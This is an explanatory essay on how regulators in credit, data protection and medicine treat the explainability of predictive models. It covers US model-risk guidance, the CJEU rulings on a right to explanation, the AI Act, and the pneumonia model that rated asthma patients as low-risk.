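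The two official baselines can also rank the reasons differently. Suppose applicants who barely pass score an average of 38 points for card use and 33 for account age. The refused applicant is then 8 points short on card use and 13 short on account age, so account age comes first. The lender may use either baseline. The choice hardly matters here, because both factors fit on the notice, but it can change which reasons the applicant sees when there are 19 factors and room for only four.

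Shapley values raise the same problem. On a scorecard that adds up points, the Shapley value of a factor is the applicant's points minus the average points of the people she is compared with, called the background data. If the background is all applicants, the values are −20 for card use and −15 for account age, as in the table. If it is one imaginary applicant with a perfect score, they are −30 and −50. A developer who accepts a software package's default background may be choosing, without noticing, the reasons the lender must legally give the applicant.

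Neither ranking shows her how to get the loan. She is 20 points short. Raising her card-use score to the average of 50 would be just enough, but raising her account-age score to the average would only bring her to 65. The lender can comply by writing "card use" and "account age", without saying in which direction or by how much either would have to change. A counterfactual would be more useful to her, but the commentary does not require one.

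### What supervisors asked for in 2011

Bank supervisors treated models as a possible source of losses for banks. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It shaped American practice for fifteen years. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. A sound model can therefore carry high risk if a bank misuses it, for example by applying a mortgage model to car loans.

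The guidance relied on "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are independent enough to object, skilled enough to find faults and influential enough to get them corrected. These people validate the model in three ways:

- *Conceptual soundness.* They review the model's design, assumptions, variables and data. The theory and logic should be well documented and generally have support from published research and sound industry practice.
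- *Ongoing monitoring.* They check that the model still works as intended when products, customers or markets change. If loan officers often overrule it, and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs revision.
- *Outcomes analysis.* They compare predictions with results, for instance by checking whether about 12% of the borrowers rated at 12% went on to default.

Monitoring and outcomes analysis work on any model, but conceptual soundness is harder to establish for a model made of a thousand decision trees than for a scorecard. A developer can defend each line of a scorecard with what lenders know about borrowers. For the trees, the developer can document the algorithm that grew them, but nobody can give a reason for each of their 31,000 thresholds.

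The guidance offered sensitivity analysis as a partial solution. Validators make small changes to the inputs and check whether the output moves more than expected. If the estimated risk jumps from 15% to 27% as credit use passes 50%, they can ask whether risk really rises so abruptly or whether the training data contained a quirk. They can also change several inputs together to look for unexpected interactions. These tests give them some understanding of the model as a whole, which the applicant's notice does not provide or need to provide.

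### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three kinds of validation but is looser in several respects:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that uses statistical or similar theory to produce estimates | Only a complex one, excluding simple arithmetic and rules without such theory behind them |
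| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Conceptual soundness | Review of theory, assumptions and data | Interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of theory |
| Status | Sets out supervisory expectations | Not enforceable, and non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

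Supervisors can no longer fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads the bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices.

The change to conceptual soundness makes a model built from a thousand decision trees easier to defend. A validator who cannot trace the model to a theory may instead rely on "interpretability measures", which the guidance does not define. Explanation methods often disagree, so a bank would benefit from recording which measure it uses, what the measure is meant to show, and what result would count against the model. Otherwise, a validator could run several methods and report only the most reassuring result.

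At the same time, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the withdrawal of more detailed US guidance, namely the agency's 1997 document on credit-scoring models and its handbook on model risk. Under the handbook's 2021 edition, examiners were to consider whether a model's explainability was adequate for its use. The OCC also said the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

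SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or AI agents. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI following an executive order. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, but applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so the lender's trees remain under the April guidance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among several factors that banks could use to rate a system's risk, along with how serious and how reversible its decisions are. The framework sets no enforceable standards and does not change banks' legal obligations. A bank that let a language model refuse loans would still have to give each applicant accurate reasons, and the model's explanation of its own decision might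 not provide them.

Bank examiners are asking about AI even though guidance has loosened. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a new set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group.

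### The Financial Stability Institute's proposal

In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed guidance from five countries. The Institute is the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors. They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. By these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but an explainable model may still be a black box. They acknowledge that NIST uses the two words almost the other way round.

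One review found that few national authorities had issued guidance on model risk, and that this guidance usually focused on the models banks use to calculate required capital. Only a couple of the documents mentioned explainability. The others only implied it, for example by requiring that directors understand the models or that validators assess their soundness. Most of the guidance also did not cover customers, who might want a simple explanation and a way to complain.

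Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that when rules match scrutiny to risk, a bank will probably rate a model it cannot explain as high-risk, so the strictest explanation requirements apply to the models that are hardest to explain. They doubt that post hoc methods can solve this problem, because the explanations may be inaccurate, unstable or misleading, and there is no accepted way to tell when one is correct. They therefore suggest using several methods for different audiences.

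Their main proposal is that supervisors should openly accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. It has several parts:

1. The bank shows why it needs a complex model, by comparing it with simpler ones under a variety of conditions.
2. If the complex model falls somewhat short of the explainability standard but performs "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor may allow it anyway, taking into account how risky its use is.
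3. The bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests (some by outsiders), monitoring, better control of data and human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers stop the model in extreme situations.
4. Where a failure could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank must be ready to stop using the model quickly.

They set no threshold for a significant improvement, so a supervisor would have to decide, for example, whether an increase in AUC from 0.80 to 0.81 is enough.

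Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want tighter limits on models that calculate capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must have available to absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital, so a bank saves money if its own model rates its loans as safe. The international Basel III rules limit this saving with an output floor. As a simplified example, suppose a bank's loans count as $100 million under the supervisors' standard formula and $60 million under the bank's model. With a floor of 72.5%, the bank must count them as at least $72.5 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest either setting a stricter floor for complex AI models or allowing these models only for certain risks and loans. With a floor of 85%, the same loans would count as $85 million, and the bank would gain much less from an overly optimistic model.

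The paper gives its authors' views and is not binding. Its case for waivers assumes that complex models perform better. But it notes that the Global Risk Institute and Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, wrote in 2023 that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones.

### Where supervisors differ

National authorities disagree most clearly about models that a bank buys. The strictest rule covered by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues comes from the United Arab Emirates' central bank, which says a bank must not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information available. The American guidance SR 11-7 similarly allowed more reliance on sensitivity analysis and comparison with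 other models. Under the Japanese and American approaches, a lender could buy scores from a company that keeps its formula secret and test them from outside. The Emirati rule would prevent this, however well the scores predicted default.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority treats a lack of explainability as one factor that makes a model complex, and complexity calls for closer scrutiny. The Canadian supervisor's 2023 draft guideline would have validators check that the people concerned with a model can understand it. This is closer to Tomsett and colleagues' question of *to whom* a system is interpretable, and it could mean different tests for directors and loan officers.

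The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested in 2025 that insurers could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. A lender taking the second approach could compare its scorecard with a tree-based model, investigate the applicants whose results differ most, and improve the scorecard. It would still base every decision on the scorecard.

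### What lenders use

Banks have been cautious about using AI for important decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that most applications in finance serve internal productivity. Even in the most tightly regulated area, though, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its capital requirement for credit risk. In a 2024 British survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, financial firms most often explained their models with SHAP and other measures of feature importance. Half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

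In an industry survey by the Institute of International Finance and EY, explainability was the top AI issue firms raised with supervisors. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported that when US regulators asked for information about machine learning, some banks feared this would lead to new rules that discouraged better credit models.

Several features of the rules favour the logistic scorecard. The CFPB's suggested methods for choosing reasons assume that each factor has its own points, as it does on a scorecard. Validators can examine a scorecard line by line. A more complex model is likely to get a higher risk rating and therefore more frequent and intensive checks, which cost money every year. If the gain in accuracy is as small as it was in the FICO challenge, the lender may never recover that cost. These are sensible grounds for keeping a scorecard, but it is hard to know how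 much they influence lenders compared with habit or the expense of replacing a working system.

### Blocked models and hidden errors

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, argues that SR 11-7 was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, whereas its replacement also recognises the risk of not using models. That second risk falls on customers as well as banks. If the thousand trees rank applicants better than the scorecard, the lender can approve more people at the same default rate. A rule that excludes the trees would therefore deny some good borrowers loans and leave the lender with more bad debts than necessary among those it approves.

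The argument for strictness is that lending errors show up slowly and incompletely. Federal Reserve staff had to follow borrowers for 18 months to label them good or bad. SR 11-7 noted that in good economic times, risk estimates can become too optimistic before any losses reveal it. A lender also learns only what happens to the people it approves. If the trees wrongly classify everyone who has recently moved house as a bad risk, those applicants never get a chance to repay, so comparing predictions with outcomes among approved borrowers won't expose the mistake. Someone has to find it by reading or probing the model.

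The experiments with apartment prices and with data scientists showed that people can miss a model's faults even when the model is readable. A readable model may help bank validators more, because they have more time than those participants and finding faults is their job. But if a bank adopts a scorecard to meet strict rules and then validates it carelessly, it loses some accuracy and gains little protection.

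The safeguards that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, such as stability tests and circuit breakers, can detect a model that suddenly behaves oddly, but not one that has treated recent movers unfairly since the lender adopted it, because that model is stable. This makes waivers easier to justify for fraud detection, where a missed fraud often comes to light within weeks, than for refusing loans. Capital models have a similar weakness because they estimate losses in rare, severe downturns. A tighter floor at least limits the damage if they are wrong.

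Requiring a bank to first compare its complex model with simpler ones is useful in any case, because it measures the difference in accuracy on the bank's own borrowers instead of relying on a general argument. The comparison may show that a simpler model is just as accurate. If the complex tree models do predict better, a supervisor can waive part of its own standard, but it cannot waive the applicant's right under Regulation B to specific and accurate reasons, which applies however well a model predicts.

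## European law on automated decisions

The European Union's strongest right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, whereas an American lender must give a refused applicant its reasons whether or not a machine made the decision. The EU right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle personal data, including banks, phone companies and employers. Because the regulation's wording is unclear, lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed, until the EU's highest court confirmed it in February 2025.

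### The articles and the recital

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

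Three other articles require an organisation that makes such decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to state the decisions' significance and envisaged consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15 when the person asks for the information.

According to recital 71 of the GDPR, the safeguards for automated decisions should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but do not create duties. The first example of a significant automated decision in recital 71 is the refusal of an online credit application.

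### A disputed right

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would effectively create such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could find out, for example, whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. Lipton cited their article, but thought that what form the explanation would take and how anyone could prove it correct were open questions.

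Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works from an explanation of a particular decision. The lender would give the first kind by writing "we look at your credit history, and recent applications count against you". It would give the second by writing "we refused you because your oldest account is two years old and you use 60% of your credit". They argued that the GDPR required only the first kind, for these reasons:

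- The European Parliament had wanted the right to an explanation in the binding text. The final version mentions it only in the recital, so the omission looks deliberate.
- Organisations have to provide the information under Articles 13 and 14 before they make any decision, so it can only describe the system.
- Article 15 uses the same words as those two articles, and the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future.

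The point about the recital is strong. The argument about Article 15 is weaker, because a person can request information under that article after a refusal, when she needs it to contest the decision. Selbst and Powles (2017) made a similar case in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that information is meaningful if it helps people exercise their rights.

The distinction also matters less for some models than for others. An applicant who has the five-line card and her own credit record can work out why the lender refused her, so describing the system also explains the decision. If the lender uses the thousand trees, she can learn almost nothing about her own case from a general description of them.

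### When a score counts as a decision

Before ruling on explanations, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another uses it to reject a customer. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

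The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. Otherwise, a bank would have had to explain a score without having the formula, while the agency that calculated it would have had no duty to explain it.

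Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". In the German case, banks refused almost everyone with a low score. A lender whose officers often approve people with low scores would have a better argument that the score is only one consideration.

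The ruling did not settle how much the agency has to explain, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. That question came from Austria.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

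The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, thought the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what she was owed. The expert's list included:

- the data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

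The expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether her score was consistent with them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The court compared language versions of "meaningful information". The Dutch and Portuguese wording suggests that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be significant. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It relied most on the article's purpose, since people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It also cited recital 71 in support of the right, although Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had said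 that the recital could not create one.

An organisation must explain, concisely and clearly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can tell which of their data it used. It must do this even when the process is complex, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's formula would therefore not have been enough by itself. The judges also cited earlier guidelines by European data protection authorities, under which an organisation does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm.

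This requires a local explanation that an ordinary person can follow. The model need not be simulatable, so the lender may keep using its thousand trees. A printout of the 5,000 comparisons behind one estimate would not meet the requirement. A post hoc explanation is acceptable as long as it describes what the model did. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation of some other process, which was Lipton's main worry.

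In CK's case, the CJEU held that if the score she received indicated good credit and the real assessment did not, the agency has to explain the difference. The lender could face a similar problem wherever a rule list that imitates its trees disagrees with them.

### Who sees the trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU found that rule incompatible with the GDPR, because a country cannot decide in advance whether access or secrecy should prevail in every case. A company that believes the requested information contains a trade secret, or personal data about other people, has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Protecting secrets must not result in withholding all the information.

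The company can no longer decide for itself whether its secrecy claim is valid, but the applicant may still be unable to check the explanation she receives. She has a separate right to see whether her personal data are correct, but to find out whether the company used them as it says, she may have to depend on an official who has seen the formula. That official may need technical help, as the Vienna court did.

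The process can also be slow. CK had won her order more than five years before the CJEU sent the case back to Vienna. The judges assumed that people who understand a decision are better able to contest it. That is a good reason for a legal right, but a judgment cannot show how many people succeed in using that right. The experiments described earlier mostly tested people who make decisions, not people affected by them.

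### Scorecard, Shapley list or counterfactual

The ruling gives the lender a fairly concrete test for the explanations it might send.

The five-line card should pass easily. The lender can send the refused applicant the card with her two points marked and tell her that it refuses anyone who scores two or more. She can then see all the data that mattered and how the lender used them, and check the addition. The card is a formula, but a simple one. The lender should leave out the equation that converts points into probabilities, since she does not need it.

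It is more doubtful whether a list of Shapley values would suffice. Suppose the trees' predicted risk is 27% for her and 17% for the average applicant, and the list shows credit use adding 6 points and account age adding 4. She could learn from this which facts counted most, but not where the cut-off is or whether using a little less credit would help. If the lender shows only the top few inputs, she will not learn what other data the trees used. Some versions may list her age when the trees never used it, which would mislead her about which data were used, something the CJEU said she must be able to understand.

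The judges wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied with a co-author that the right existed, had helped to propose this kind of explanation in 2017. The lender's explanation might be "we would have accepted you if you had been using 45% of your credit". The judges did not ask for the smallest possible change, which can be hard to compute.

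A single counterfactual still leaves a lot out. If an agency had marked CK down for both her address and her sex, it could truthfully tell her that she would have passed at another address. She would never learn that her sex had also counted against her, which was the factor she had most reason to contest. The safest course is to combine one or more counterfactuals with a plain list of the data used. A credit agency may also not know the lender's cut-off, in which case it can say how a change would affect the score but not whether the applicant would then get the loan.

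### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the act lists many of these uses, including credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the act, a company that develops a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is its deployer. A lender that builds and uses its own model is therefore both provider and deployer.

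Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover a system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. *Article 26*, on the EU's AI Act Service Desk site, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

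Here it is the loan officer who must understand the model well enough to know when to reject its estimate. The act does not require a transparent model or a particular explanation method. The clinicians followed a deliberately biased model even when they were shown explanations, which suggests that an overseer can have the required tools and still miss the error.

The applicant's own right is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It differs from the GDPR right in several ways:

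| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including scores on which others draw strongly | Those based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III, even if a person decides |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What she can ask for | The procedure and principles actually applied | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
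| Where the two overlap | Applies | Gives way to the other right |

Article 86 is most useful where a person makes the final decision. If the lender's officers consider each application properly and often depart from the model's estimate, the decision is probably not "solely" automated, so the GDPR right may not apply. Under the AI Act, the applicant could still ask what part the model played. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, has published an argument that the new right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR.

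BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, would interpret Article 86 more generously. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the 2025 ruling should also guide Article 86, because both concern a "meaningful" explanation that lets people use their other rights. BEUC wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and it wants deployers to provide them without waiting for a request. The comparison with the GDPR is reasonable, but Article 86 covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so the lender's validation records seem unlikely to be covered. BEUC has asked the EU for guidelines on such questions.

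### When the duties apply

The EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one of them, on quality management. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, the dates are now:

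| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The original act set August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The amendments did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives that date. The right may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until then.

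The act will also exempt a private company's high-risk system that was already in use on the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means that a lender that starts using its thousand trees in November 2027 and leaves the design alone would never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. It is unclear whether retraining the trees every month would count as a significant change. Refused applicants would still have their rights under the GDPR if the decision was solely automated.

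## Medicine: a pneumonia risk model and the rules for medical devices

The example people cite most often in favour of interpretability is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. It came from a project run by researchers in Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. Treating pneumonia in hospital costs many times as much as treating it at home, so they wanted a model that would identify patients who could safely stay at home. They trained a neural network and several simpler models, then decided that the network was too risky to use on patients.

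### How much better the network was

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. Each record held 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. They trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom about 11% had died.

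The researchers had each model pick out the patients it rated safest, then counted how many of those had died. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the safest 30% had died. Across the range tested, all eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other, and distinguishing another model from logistic regression would have taken about 450,000 patients on average. The neural network used all 46 facts about each patient and roughly 600 weights, while one of the other models used nine facts and ten parameters.

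The usual version of the story has the network winning easily. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give it an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match a separate set of 2,287 patients, for whom Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, predicted death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. Their AUCs depended on how many patients they used for training:

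| Training patients | Neural network | Logistic regression | Rules | Simple Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.850 |
| 1,200 | 0.866 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.854 |
| 1,601 | 0.863 | 0.774 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

The large gap appears only in the last row, where logistic regression got worse with more data, possibly because of how the researchers selected its inputs. Simple Bayes, which treats the findings as independent once the outcome is known, was never much more than 0.01 behind the network. Caruana and colleagues reported that the network led logistic regression by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. So the team gave up some accuracy by rejecting the network, but less than the famous figures suggest.

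### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give an example rule that predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level. They list asthma among the inputs but do not print a rule about it, so the story of the asthma rule depends on Caruana's later accounts.

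*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) recounts how the program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The doctors believed this care was effective enough to make asthma patients less likely to die than other people with pneumonia.

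The rule was accurate for the patients in the records but dangerous as a guide to the doctors' decision. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so the models learned who survives with hospital care, while the doctors needed to know who would survive at home. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when treated in hospital and 20% would die at home. A model that puts their risk at 5% will look accurate on held-out data, because the test patients were in hospital too. Adding more such records would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

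The researchers knew about this weakness in general. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that their method assumed hospital patients with very low death rates would do no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues made the same assumption in 1997 and explained that they could not avoid it because the ideal data would come from sending patients home at random, including some severely ill ones, which would be unethical. The researchers learned from the asthma rule that the assumption failed for patients with asthma.

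The team could have corrected what the network had learned about asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about the patterns they had not found. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case the network could have learned to send them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

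### A graph that doctors can edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, using the same split into training and test cases:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten joint terms | 0.858 |

They did not retrain the neural network, though Caruana later wrote that the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. Some of the new model's advantage over the logistic regression came from how it handled numbers such as age. Doctors had divided these into ranges for the logistic regression, and giving the additive model the same ranges lowered its AUC by about 0.01.

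The model with joint terms consists of 56 graphs. The one for asthma has only two points, yes and no, and again showed asthma lowering the risk. An expert can delete the graph or redraw it. In an invented example, a hospital sends home anyone whose risk is below 1%, and a patient with asthma would have a risk of 1.3% on her other facts alone:

| Value of the asthma term | Her estimated risk | Decision |
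|---|---|---|
| −0.4, as learned | 0.9% | Send home |
| 0, after deleting the graph | 1.3% | Admit |
| +0.4, after redrawing it | 1.9% | Admit |

The records include no one with asthma who stayed at home, so they cannot show which of the last two values is closer to the truth, and someone with medical knowledge has to choose. Caruana also warns against removing asthma from the data before training. Related inputs, such as wheezing, could then absorb part of the pattern and make it harder to see.

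The graphs also revealed patterns that the rule learner had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana's later account adds heart disease. He and his colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had that value.

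This kind of inspection gets harder as models grow. The same paper describes a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, trained on 195,901 patients. It performed as well as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.78. But the paper shows only the top six terms for each of three patients, and a pattern like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed among the rest.

### What a single case can show

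The pneumonia project shows that a model can pass a test on held-out patients and still be unsafe for the decision it was built to support. It does not show how often this happens. It also does not show that readable models lead to better care, because nobody compared the outcomes of patients whose doctors used the network with those of patients whose doctors used logistic regression.

Interpreting the readable model also required medical knowledge. The rule looked wrong only to people who knew something about asthma, and explaining it required doctors who knew how hospitals treat the condition. A similar rule about a less familiar condition might have gone unnoticed. Whether the pattern needs correcting also depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should keep it, since its customers with asthma will keep receiving the same care.

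The researchers found the problem in the rules and inferred that the network had learned it too. A hospital that plans to use a black box could likewise train a readable model to look for faults in its data. It would then have to fix the black box without being able to see whether the fix had worked.

### Whether doctors need reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have never had to know why a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still do not know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about the body have also led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London therefore values careful testing more than explanation, and would restrict each machine learning system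 to the tasks for which researchers have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

By that standard, the pneumonia network had not been validated. A drug trial tests the decision to give a drug by comparing patients who get it with patients who do not, whereas the researchers had tested only predictions about people already in hospital. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues described the trial that would be needed, which would give the model to randomly chosen doctors and compare how their patients fared and how many stayed at home. Reading the rule was a quicker and safer way to find the asthma problem than such a trial, which could have exposed it only by putting patients at risk and might have missed it if few of them had asthma.

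Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a conclusion similar to London's, but they argue from the weakness of post hoc explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they consider a heat map that highlights part of a chest X-ray. The highlighted area may contain the pneumonia, but the map does not show whether the model responded to the cloudy patch, the edge of the heart or some quirk of the scanner. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked at themselves. Ghassemi and her co-authors conclude that current methods cannot justify an individual decision to a doctor or patient, although developers can use them to look for faults. They recommend thorough validation instead. The experiment in which clinicians followed a deliberately biased model despite seeing image explanations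 supports their argument.

Rudin shares their distrust of post hoc explanations but concludes that hospitals should use transparent models. She cites an X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images and described the equipment rather than the patient. Using that word would raise the network's score in a test on images from the same hospitals.

Testing at a hospital that labels its images differently could expose the "portable" error, but testing at a new hospital would not expose the asthma rule if that hospital also sends asthma patients straight to intensive care. Records from 78 hospitals had not exposed it. Readable models are therefore most valuable where treatment has already changed the outcomes in the data, as it has in most hospital records. Rudin's remedy is harder to apply to X-rays, because only the last steps of the networks she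 calls interpretable are readable.

### Diagnosis by language models

The pneumonia team gave up perhaps 0.02 of AUC, but rejecting an opaque system could now mean giving up far more accuracy. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* on October 22, of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

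An earlier Microsoft paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explains how the test works. The physician or AI starts with a short summary of the case and has to request each further finding from a separate gatekeeper model, which reveals only what they ask for. The researchers evaluate the cost of visits and tests as well as the final diagnosis. MAI-DxO uses language models to simulate a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose the next test.

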